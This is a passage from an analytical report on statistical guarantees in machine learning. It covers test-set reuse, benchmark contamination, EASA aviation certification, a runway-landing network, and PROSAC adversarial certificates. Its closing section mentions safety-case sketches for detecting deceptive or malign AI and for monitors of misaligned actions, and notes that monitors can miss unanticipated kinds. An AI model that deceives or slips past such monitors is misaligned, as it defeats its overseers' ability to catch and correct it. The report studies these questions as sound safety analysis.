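The limit in the second row is close to the best possible. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by Dwork and colleagues, gives an efficient algorithm whose required sample size grows with the square root of the number of queries. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do much better on arbitrary queries. The Ladder avoids this obstacle because it estimates only the best score so far. It works less well if participants open extra accounts because, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

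These results describe growth rates, and the proven guarantees require very large samples. Suppose an organizer wants scores accurate to one percentage point at 95% confidence. For 100 models chosen in advance, the union bound requires 41,471 examples. For 100 adaptive submissions, the Ladder's theorem requires about 40 million, and Thresholdout's requires about 138 million even with a budget of one. Using a fresh holdout set for each submission would require only 4.1 million examples in total. The Ladder improves on fresh holdout sets when there are very many submissions, since it requires only about 71 million examples for a million submissions. Both methods can work with far less data than their proofs require, but developers then have experimental evidence instead of a guarantee.

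### Little overfitting on Kaggle

Reusing a test set has often done less damage than the worst case allows. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, used for scores during the competition, and a private part, used to decide the winner. If participants had overfitted to the public part, their private scores would be lower than their public scores.

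In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores matched closely overall. The exception had a flawed split between public and private test data. Among the top 10% of submissions, two more competitions showed substantial differences between the two scores. One had a public test set of only 90 examples, and the other took its roughly 4,000 test examples from seven people. Elsewhere, the differences were typically below one percentage point, even in competitions with tens of thousands of submissions. The ImageNet replication described earlier also found little sign of overfitting from test set reuse.

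Blum and Hardt offer the explanation that participants are in effect following the Ladder's rule if they use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best.

This is good evidence that reused test sets can still guide research, but weaker support for the running certificate. One percentage point hardly matters for a model with 55% accuracy, like the leading ones in one of these competitions, but it could double the error rate of a detector that must err on at most 1% of images. Roelofs and colleagues also found more gaps between public and private scores than chance would produce under an idealized model, especially among the best submissions. Some of these gaps may have arisen because many participants submitted similar models.

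### Test questions in the training data

Training data can contain the test questions, a problem called *contamination*. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February 2026 audit of it. The auditors used one language model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or the original programmers' solutions, which indicates that this material was in their training data.

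The audit did not establish how far this had raised scores. If a model has memorized 20% of the tasks and can solve 60% of the rest, it scores 68%. Faulty tests can lower scores. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that reject correct solutions. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken.

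Counting attempts does not correct for contamination, because even a model tested only once may have memorized every answer. Developers need test data that the model cannot have seen, such as private tasks written after its training data were collected. They can also remove contaminated examples if they can identify them without looking at the model's answers. For example, if 149 of the 299 runway images were in the training data, the other 150 support an error limit of 2.0%.

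## Generalization bounds in aviation certification documents

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, expects companies seeking approval for a machine learning system to supply a generalization bound. Objective LM-04 in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024) reads, "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". Under objective LM-14, applicants should also verify those bounds with test data.

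### Objectives LM-04 and LM-14

EASA defines the generalization gap as the absolute difference between the error on the training data and the out-of-sample error, its term for the true error. It correctly defines δ as a probability over the possible data sets of a fixed size, so 95% confidence cannot be read as 95% of images or flights.

EASA also concludes that bounds for large models are often too loose unless developers have an unreasonable amount of training data. Its example is the VC formula from the section on convergence rates, which requires 124 billion images at a VC dimension of one million. Until tighter bounds are available, EASA points applicants to bounds computed in the testing phase, which do not depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set. The running certificate is a bound of this kind.

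When EASA relates the theorem to flying, it describes the gap as the difference between performance in development and the performance "guaranteed during operations", and it calls the out-of-sample error the "expected operational error". This wording can mislead readers, because the out-of-sample error equals the expected operational error only if images in service come from the same distribution as the data.

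This condition is easy to miss because EASA's formula describes data sets as drawn from the "input space". An input space is a set of possible images and does not determine how often each one occurs. Suppose two airlines both fly in sunshine and snow, and the detector errs on half of all snow images and no others. If 1% of the first airline's approaches and 20% of the second's are in snow, the error rates are 0.5% and 10%, although the input space is the same.

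EASA addresses this problem in other objectives. Some concern whether the data represent the operating conditions, and LM-13 calls for separate tests in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. An applicant who cites LM-04 alone as a guarantee about operations leaves out the objectives that guarantee depends on.

EASA's explanation of an independent test set is also weaker than what the theorem requires. EASA says the test set should share no data points with the training and validation data. Developers could satisfy this by training on the odd frames of a video and testing on the even ones, even though every test image would then have a near-copy in the training data. EASA does add that more critical applications should have stricter independence requirements.

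LM-14 is less demanding than it sounds. If a detector makes no training errors and the applicant offers a bound of 55% on the generalization gap, the VC formula's value for 10 million images, then any test error below 55% is consistent with the bound. A looser bound is therefore easier to verify. If the applicant computes the bound from the test set, as EASA suggests, checking it against the same test set adds nothing, because the bound is the test error plus a margin. The check is informative only if the bound comes from other data. Even then, one test set cannot confirm δ, which describes what would happen over many data sets.

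Several neighbouring objectives guard against mistakes described in earlier sections:

- LM-09 requires applicants to pass the final test results to the safety assessment and to explain any divergence between their metrics and those used for LM-04. An applicant who bounded the cross-entropy but reports an error rate would have to account for the difference.
- LM-06 requires applicants to document later changes to the model, such as rounding its weights, and to assess their effect.
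- EASA warns that if poor test results send developers back to the data or the training, the test set may no longer be valid and they may need a new one.

LM-04 is guidance rather than law. EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, the second proposal it planned for 2026 and the industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 are separate texts. Applicants should look for any binding requirements in the wording of those texts and not assume that LM-04 carries over to them.

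### The European reports behind the guidance

LM-04 grew out of a project between EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops autopilot software. EASA announced their first report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, in 2020, and said that the project had relied on certain assumptions and a specific use case. The report introduced *learning assurance*, a development process meant to show that a machine learning application will behave as intended. In a presentation of the report, EASA called the generalization guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of learning assurance. Yet EASA also cites the report for the finding that bounds for large networks are often too loose, so training-set bounds could not usually supply this guarantee.

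The second project, which ended in 2021, turned to conditions that a theorem alone cannot establish. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the current version of the project's report, requires that inputs in service fit the distribution identified during development, which it calls an essential prerequisite. It also requires that performance guarantees still hold when the model is moved from the development computers to the aircraft. A footnote corrects a "somewhat misleading" phrase in the first report about when developers may use the test set. It says they may evaluate several models on it but must control this carefully to avoid invalidating the guarantees.

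EASA expected a further research project, MLEAP, to refine the methods for meeting LM-04 and LM-14. The project's final report is the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. It updates a classification of bounds from the first EASA and Daedalean report, and lists "misunderstanding of the generalisation bounds" among the pitfalls that can harm a system's performance. Its explanation is that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalization. This confuses whether a bound is valid with whether it ranks models correctly, since a valid bound can rank models in the wrong order and still be true of each of them.

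The consortium's results on data matter more for what can be "guaranteed during operations". The consortium tested methods for assessing whether a data set is complete and representative, and identified more than fifteen factors that affect the assessment. No method could isolate even some of them. The methods helped organize an assessment, but their results were still "fuzzy" and required expert analysis. An applicant who calculates ε and δ to several decimal places must therefore still rely largely on judgement to claim that the data resemble future flights.

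Two of the project's three test applications show how much the need for a bound varies. In one, a network has to reproduce the lookup tables of a collision avoidance system for drones. Developers can compare the network with every table entry, so they need no bound for those entries. In the other, a system looks for damage on aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. If accuracy means the share of images classified correctly, and at most 5% of images show damage, a system that never reports damage meets the target, so a bound guaranteeing 95% accuracy would not show that the system can detect damage.

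### Daedalean's runway landing system

The closest real counterpart to the runway detector is a landing system that Daedalean studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system works. One neural network finds the runway in the camera image, a second estimates six quantities that describe the runway's outline, and conventional software turns these into the aircraft's position. The 2021 report does not represent FAA policy.

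Balduzzi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about bounds as EASA. They describe newer bounds as better than the classical ones but still weak, and cite one for ImageNet that guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% when validation accuracy was 65%. They recommend using evaluation data for the actual performance limit and using complexity-based bounds to check for overfitting. They only had time to carry out the first part.

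The second network outputs an uncertainty for each quantity. Balduzzi and colleagues divided each error by that uncertainty and assumed that the resulting *normalized errors* follow a normal distribution. They calculated limits on the mean and standard deviation of these errors for all six quantities, with a total δ of one in ten million. For the horizontal position of the vanishing point, where the edges of the runway would meet in the image, the limits are 0.255 and 0.313 for the mean and 0.37 and 0.739 for the standard deviation.

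Balduzzi and colleagues make clear that these limits illustrate a method and do not certify the system. The calculation uses a test set of one million images, which they did not have, so they assumed, "optimistically", that it would give the same errors they observed on validation data. They also left out one runway because the errors there were biased, probably for lack of training data. Including it would have shifted the predicted glide slope, the angle of descent. The limits therefore describe runways on which the network had no obvious bias, and an airline cannot use them to tell whether a new runway is one of those.

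The calculation also treats the images as independent. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million images at 6 per second would take 46 hours of flight, and that 20 annotators would need about six weeks to label them. They also measured how long errors persist and found correlation times of about three seconds, or 18 images. For estimating a mean, the million images would be equivalent to about 56,000 independent ones, and the margin around each mean would grow from 0.029 to 0.12.

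The margin in this case leaves some room for the loss, since it allows for a standard deviation of up to 5 and the observed ones were below 0.75. A less cautious calculation could therefore make up for the correlation. At 30 images per second, a million images would take only nine hours of flight but would be worth about 11,000 independent ones, and the margin would no longer be large enough. Neither calculation accounts for errors that persist throughout a runway, like those on the runway that was left out.

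Limits on the mean and standard deviation also do little to constrain rare, large errors. The upper ends of the two ranges for the vanishing point are a mean of 0.313 and a standard deviation of 0.739. If the normalized errors are exactly normal with those values, an error of 5 or more occurs about once in nine billion images. Another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation could produce such an error on 2.4% of images. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the errors departed from a normal distribution mostly in the extremes, where a landing system's dangerous errors would lie.

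They also acknowledge gaps in the data. When they divided the possible positions of the aircraft into 1,000 cells, about 300 contained no training or validation images. These cells correspond to dangerous flight situations, such as being far to the side of a nearby runway, where data is difficult to collect. An average over the other 700 cells gives no information about them.

### From errors on images to failures in flight

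Balduzzi and colleagues then estimate how often the whole system would lose the runway. Its tracker follows the runway from image to image and loses it only after a set number of consecutive misses. They assume that the first network misses the runway in 10% of images, that these misses are independent, and that the track lasts five minutes.

| Consecutive misses before the tracker gives up | Chance of losing the runway in five minutes |
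|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.000016% |

Requiring ten misses instead of five reduces the probability of losing the runway by a factor of 100,000 if the misses are independent. Suppose instead that misses come in blocks of three seconds, the correlation time measured for the second network, and that the first network misses the runway throughout 10% of the blocks. A five-minute track contains 100 blocks, so the tracker loses the runway at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^100, or 99.997%. The error rate per image is 10% in both cases. Balduzzi and colleagues assume independence for simplicity and say that a complete assessment would include correlations.

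Balduzzi and colleagues' analysis of false detections depends on the same assumption. If spurious detections appear at random places, several in a row will rarely line up well enough for the tracker to accept them as a runway. But a stretch of road can look like a runway in every image. The false detections in the flight tests were of this recurring kind, and the researchers attribute them mostly to a lack of data and to a setting chosen to avoid missed runways.

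The flight tests consisted of 18 approaches in Florida, and the system temporarily lost its guidance function during two of them. Even if the approaches were independent, the upper bound on the rate of such losses would be 31% per approach at 95% confidence. The tests were meant to show how an experimental system behaved, and they could not have confirmed a probability of 0.000016%.

Balduzzi and colleagues classify wrong guidance during an autonomous landing as minor if a higher-level system detects it, because the aircraft can abandon the approach, and as catastrophic if nothing detects it, because the aircraft may fly into the ground. To calculate a failure rate per flight hour, engineers therefore need the probability of wrong guidance per approach, the number of approaches per flight hour and the probability that the monitor misses the error. They need separate evidence for the monitor's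 miss probability, and that evidence must apply to cases in which the guidance is wrong, since fog could cause both the network and a monitor that uses the same camera to fail.

### A proposal to put bounds into hazard probabilities

In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) propose using a generalization bound directly in a hazard analysis.

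1. Safety standards define risk partly through probability. For example, a *tolerable hazard rate* is the highest acceptable rate of a given hazard.
2. Engineers routinely calculate failure probabilities for hardware. For new software they usually cannot, and they rely on a rigorous development process instead.
3. For a classifier learned from data, a generalization bound limits the probability of a wrong answer.
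4. Once engineers understand how a wrong answer leads to a hazard, they can convert this limit into a limit on the probability of the hazard and compare it with the tolerable rate.
5. If the limit is too high, the developers add training data and repeat the process.

The proposal is attractive because it would give learned components a number that conventional software usually lacks. Kaindl and Kramer are also right to prefer the bound to the observed error rate. The runway detector made no errors in 299 images, so an engineer who used the observed rate would enter an error probability of zero and conclude that the detector can never cause an accident.

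For a single use of the classifier, step 4 amounts to

probability of hazard ≤ ε × (probability of hazard, given an error) + probability of hazard from other causes.

If ε = 1% and one error in 1,000 leads to a hazard, the detector contributes at most one hazard per 100,000 images. But the running certificate does not establish the one-in-1,000 figure, because the test produced no errors to study. If the detector errs mainly in snow, when the crew cannot see the runway either, almost every error might lead to a hazard. The limit would then be close to one hazard per 100 images, even though the bound and the test results would be the same.

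The table lists the premises that the whole argument needs.

| Premise | How Kaindl and Kramer treat it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in service follow the distribution of the data | They state it and warn that their own procedure may violate it | The airline adds a new airport |
| The bound is tight enough to use | They say that useful bounds for deep learning are "just about to emerge" | The limit exceeds the tolerable rate whatever the true error is |
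| Engineers know how errors lead to the hazard | They make it a condition of the calculation | Errors occur mostly when nobody can correct them |
| The bounded error is the event that matters | They distinguish a wrong answer from a failure | A bound on all errors hides which ones are dangerous |
| δ covers every round of the process | They do not discuss it | After ten rounds at 95% confidence each, the union bound guarantees only 50% |
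| The number of uses per hour is known, and their dependence where it matters | They do not discuss it | One long run of errors defeats a filter designed for isolated ones |

The first premise conflicts with step 5. Kaindl and Kramer advise adding "edge cases" (unusual and difficult inputs) when the bound is too high. Suppose developers add enough edge cases to make up half of the images in both training and the test. The new detector handles every edge case but errs on 1.2% of ordinary images. Its error on the mixture is 0.6%, so it passes the 299-image test 17% of the time. In service, where edge cases are rare, its error is close to 1.2%, so the certificate is false whenever the detector passes. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that added data may break the assumption of a single distribution, and call their procedure a heuristic use of statistics.

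They define an error as a wrong answer and a failure as the complete loss of a component's ability to perform its function, and they treat hazards as arising through failures. In the landing system, however, a complete loss of guidance is only a minor problem if a higher-level system detects it, while undetected wrong guidance can be catastrophic even though the component appears to work. An analysis that starts from loss of function could therefore miss the most dangerous case.

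The confidence parameter δ also has to appear in the final result. An engineer can report a hazard rate "at 95% confidence", as in the running certificate. The engineer has to add δ to ε to get a single probability that also covers an unlucky data sample, as in the earlier conversion to an expected error. With δ = 5%, that sum is at least 5%, even if ε is one in a billion.

Kaindl and Kramer suggest giving each operating context, such as a Californian highway or an old Italian city, its own failure probability, as is done for hardware at different temperatures. This would help with errors that concentrate in one context, provided that engineers know the contexts in advance and have enough data from each. The system must also recognize which context it is in, and a mistake there would apply the wrong failure probability to every decision that follows. Kaindl and Kramer leave such a mechanism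 to future work. They still predict that, once the theory and practice are in place, the safety risks of these systems "will be precisely known". That is too strong, because a bound gives only an upper limit, which may be far above the true risk.

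## Statistical guarantees in claims about AI safety and regulation

Outside aviation, some researchers offer statistical certificates as evidence that an AI system meets a legal duty. In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose one for image classifiers under adversarial attack. They call a model "(α, ζ)-safe" if it passes, and write that such guarantees "can be used to satisfy regulatory requirements".

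### The PROSAC test

For each image, the attacker's program searches for a small change that makes the model misclassify it. The tester fixes this program and its *budget*, the largest change it may make. The program also has settings, such as the number of search steps, which the attacker may pick from a finite list. For each setting, the *adversarial risk* is the probability that the model classifies a random image correctly but misclassifies the attacked version. The limit on this risk is α, and ζ plays the role of δ. The test has three steps.

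1. Attack n fresh images with each setting and count the successes.
2. For each setting, calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that its risk is above α, as in Learn then Test.
3. Certify the model if the highest of these p-values is at most ζ.

Unlike Learn then Test, PROSAC needs no correction for testing many settings. The attacker chooses the setting, so every setting on the list must pass. If one has a risk above α, it passes with probability at most ζ, and adding more settings can only make a certificate harder to get.

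Feng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images in their experiments, with α = 10% and ζ = 5%. A model passes under their formula if no setting succeeds on more than 80 of the images. The exact binomial calculation behind the running certificate would also be valid here, and it allows 84. They tested nine models against several attacks. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same type, and vision transformers did better than ResNets, an older design. Training on attacked images generally improved a model's results under attack but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images.

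The test can reject good models, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. A model with a true risk of 8% passes only about 53% of the time, even if the attacker has just one setting.

Checking a long list of settings takes a lot of computing, so the paper also offers a search that tries only some of them. The search returns the average of the p-values it has seen, which can be lower than the highest. If nine are close to zero and the tenth is 0.4, the average is about 0.04, which is below ζ even though one setting should have failed the model. The theorem for the search corrects for this with a threshold stricter than ζ, but it gives the correction only up to an unstated constant, so developers cannot calculate the threshold they need. In a trial with 100 settings, the search gave a more cautious value than checking every setting, but developers can avoid the problem with a list that short by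 checking all of it.

### What "safe" means in PROSAC

Several phrases in the paper go beyond what the test supports.

| Wording | What the test supports |
|---|---|
| The model is "safe" | One kind of attack, within one budget, succeeds on at most 10% of images |
| The risk is below α "with a probability higher than 1 − ζ" | A model with a risk above α passes with probability at most ζ |
| The result holds "independently of how the attacker chooses the attack hyperparameters" | It holds for every setting on a list fixed in advance |
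| "Provably safe" | The proof covers the test's rate of false certificates, if the images are i.i.d. |

The phrase in the second row is the misreading of the confidence parameter described earlier, though Feng and colleagues introduce it as speaking "more loosely". Their formal definition has a related problem. It calls a model safe if the test would wrongly certify it with probability at most ζ, but a valid test meets this condition for every model, including those that fail the test. They evidently mean the models that pass.

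The adversarial risk also leaves out images that the model gets wrong without an attack, so a classifier that is wrong on every image has an adversarial risk of zero and always passes. If a model misclassifies 25% of ordinary images and has an adversarial risk of 5%, it can misclassify up to 30% of attacked images.

An average over random images is also a poor measure of protection against an attacker. If an attack works on 10% of runway images, an attacker who can choose the approach will pick one that produces such an image, so the attack will succeed every time even though the (10%, 5%) certificate still holds.

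### What the EU AI Act asks for

Feng and colleagues present PROSAC as a tool to help providers comply with the EU AI Act. Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. It also requires, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples, data poisoning and other attacks.

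The article sets no error tolerance or confidence level and does not call for a mathematical guarantee. A PROSAC certificate could be evidence about adversarial examples, but it covers one version of a model on one distribution, so it cannot show consistent performance over a lifecycle. It also does not address data poisoning.

A misreading is more likely when providers apply Article 15. It requires them to declare a system's accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but it doesn't specify whether to give the observed accuracy or a lower confidence limit. For the runway detector, the observed accuracy is 100% and the lower limit is 99%. A buyer who sees only "100% accurate" would not know that the figure comes from 299 images.

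### Contracts for language-model agents

Bensalem and colleagues use the word "guarantee" more carefully. In their proposal for agents built on language models, it means a bound on a probability "rather than deterministic proofs". They describe a robot in a care home that visits residents and brings them water. Three layers of checks control it:

- The user layer compares the robot's plan with its instructions and the home's policies before the robot moves.
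- The operational layer checks whether the robot is authorized to act in its current surroundings.
- The functional layer controls its movements, for example by limiting the force of its arm.

Each of the three layers has a contract stating that if an assumption holds, a certain property holds with some probability. Each layer's property satisfies the next layer's assumption, and the system is safe if all three properties hold. If each property fails on 1% of tasks, then by the union bound the system is safe on at least 97% of tasks.

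The paper also adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together to get what it presents as a sharper lower limit, but this formula is wrong. Suppose a fault in a shared language model makes all three layers fail on the same 1% of tasks. The system is then safe on 99% of tasks, but the formula gives 97% + 3 × 1% = 100%. Adding only the two largest of the three joint probabilities would give a valid limit, which is 99% here.

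Developers would still have to estimate these probabilities. Suppose they treat whole tasks as independent examples and want to show, at 95% confidence, that the system is safe on at least 97% of them. If they limit each layer's failure rate to 1%, they need 408 tasks without a failure in any layer. If they test the whole system directly, they need only 299 tasks without a failure to show that it is safe on at least 99%, at the same confidence. The layered approach has other advantages, such as showing which check failed. But Bensalem and colleagues say that if developers replace the language model, they can keep the contracts but must estimate all the probabilities again.

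Defining the event whose probability the contract limits is a harder problem. The user layer is meant to produce a plan with no policy or ethical violations, but Bensalem and colleagues list the translation of intentions and policies into checkable rules as an open problem. Until someone solves it, "99%" can refer only to the violations that the chosen rules detect. The contracts also don't guarantee that the robot will be useful, since a layer that blocks every action would meet its safety guarantee.

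### Guarantees from world models and beliefs

Some researchers want quantitative guarantees for far more capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

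Such a proof can cover situations that appear in no data sample, and it doesn't require i.i.d. test images. It does depend on the world model and the specification, and the probability that either is wrong adds to the bound, as δ does. A 1% chance that the world model omits something important raises a bound of one in a billion to just above 1%. A system proved safe this way is "guaranteed safe" only according to the world model and specification used in the proof.

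*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that uses many hypotheses about the world instead of relying on a single world model. Each hypothesis gives a probability that an action will cause harm. The following sketch of the reasoning does not assume that the data are independent.

1. Give each hypothesis a prior weight, and let w be the weight of the true one.
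2. Update the weights with Bayes' rule as data arrive. If the true hypothesis generates the data, the average of 1 divided by its weight never rises above 1/w.
3. By Ville's inequality, which also supports the anytime-valid test, the weight of the true hypothesis then stays above δ × w forever, with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Before each action, find the highest probability of harm predicted by any hypothesis with a weight above δ × w. With the same probability, this is an upper limit on the true probability of harm for every action.

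This result covers each action in its own context, whereas the running certificate covers only an average. It assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list and has a known minimum weight, so it does not contradict the impossibility theorem for conditional coverage.

The assumption is hard to justify for the real world, and setting w low to be cautious can make the guardrail too restrictive. If w is one in a million and δ is 5%, any hypothesis with a weight above one in 20 million can block an action, so a few far-fetched hypotheses could stop the agent from doing anything. If w is set too high, the guardrail may ignore the true hypothesis.

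### Failure rates in safety cases

AI companies have begun to describe their evidence in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A bound can put an upper limit on a failure rate, but people have to decide what rate is acceptable. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that companies had not rigorously justified the specific numerical thresholds in their safety frameworks.

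Anthropic's *safety cases*, a 2024 set of hypothetical sketches, calls it "probably infeasible" to mathematically guarantee an AI system's safety in the real world. It says a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but it gives no such bounds.

One of the sketches shows how far the evidence might be from a bound. The imagined developers look for signs of deception or harmful plans inside a model's network. They test their method on three models that represent plausible forms of malign AI, and it detects every instance of misbehaviour. The developers chose these models by judgement, so no sampling theorem applies. Even if the three were random draws from all the ways a model could turn out malign, three successes would show at 95% confidence only that the method fails on at most 63% of such models.

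OpenAI took a similar position in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, which calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, and not deployment. They recommend secure test environments, tamper-proof records and live monitoring with high *recall*, the share of misaligned actions that the monitor detects.

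A monitor's recall is the share of misaligned actions it catches, and a high measured recall could be mistaken for a safety guarantee. If a monitor catches all of 299 independently drawn misaligned actions, its recall on actions of that kind is at least 99% at 95% confidence. But developers can only test it on misaligned actions they know about, and it could miss every action of a kind they did not anticipate.

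In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases as a process. It says its stricter requirements give it "greater confidence to safely move forward", which is a much weaker claim than a guarantee.

Neither Anthropic's introduction to its sketches, the press account of OpenAI's guidelines, nor Article 15 presents a measured failure rate as proof of safety. The clearest overstatements discussed here come from research papers. These texts are too few to show how often regulators or companies misread such figures elsewhere.

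### Whether to use the word "guarantee"

Feng and colleagues make a reasonable case for certificates. They argue that a provider's legal duty of care presupposes that it clearly understands how safe its models are. Without a test that has a stated tolerance and confidence level, a regulator may have only the developers' opinion. Outsiders can check such a test, and a model that fails it does not get a certificate, even if its developers trust the model.

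The objection is that "guarantee" and "safe" hide the choices behind the numbers. In PROSAC, whoever runs the test chooses the budget, which limits how much an attack can change an image. A smaller budget makes a certificate easier to get. With a budget of zero, the attacked image is identical to the original, so every model has an adversarial risk of zero. Suppose one company tells a regulator that its model is "provably safe", and another reports that an attack fooled its model on 80 of 1,000 images. Both statements could be based on the same evidence, but the first makes the model sound much safer.

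The objection is sound, but it applies to the wording, not the test. The first company could instead write: "We tested the model against one kind of attack with a fixed budget. No listed setting fooled it on more than 80 of 1,000 images. If any setting had a true success rate above 10%, the chance of this result would be at most 5%." A regulator could then ask why the company chose that attack and budget, and whether a 10% success rate is acceptable.
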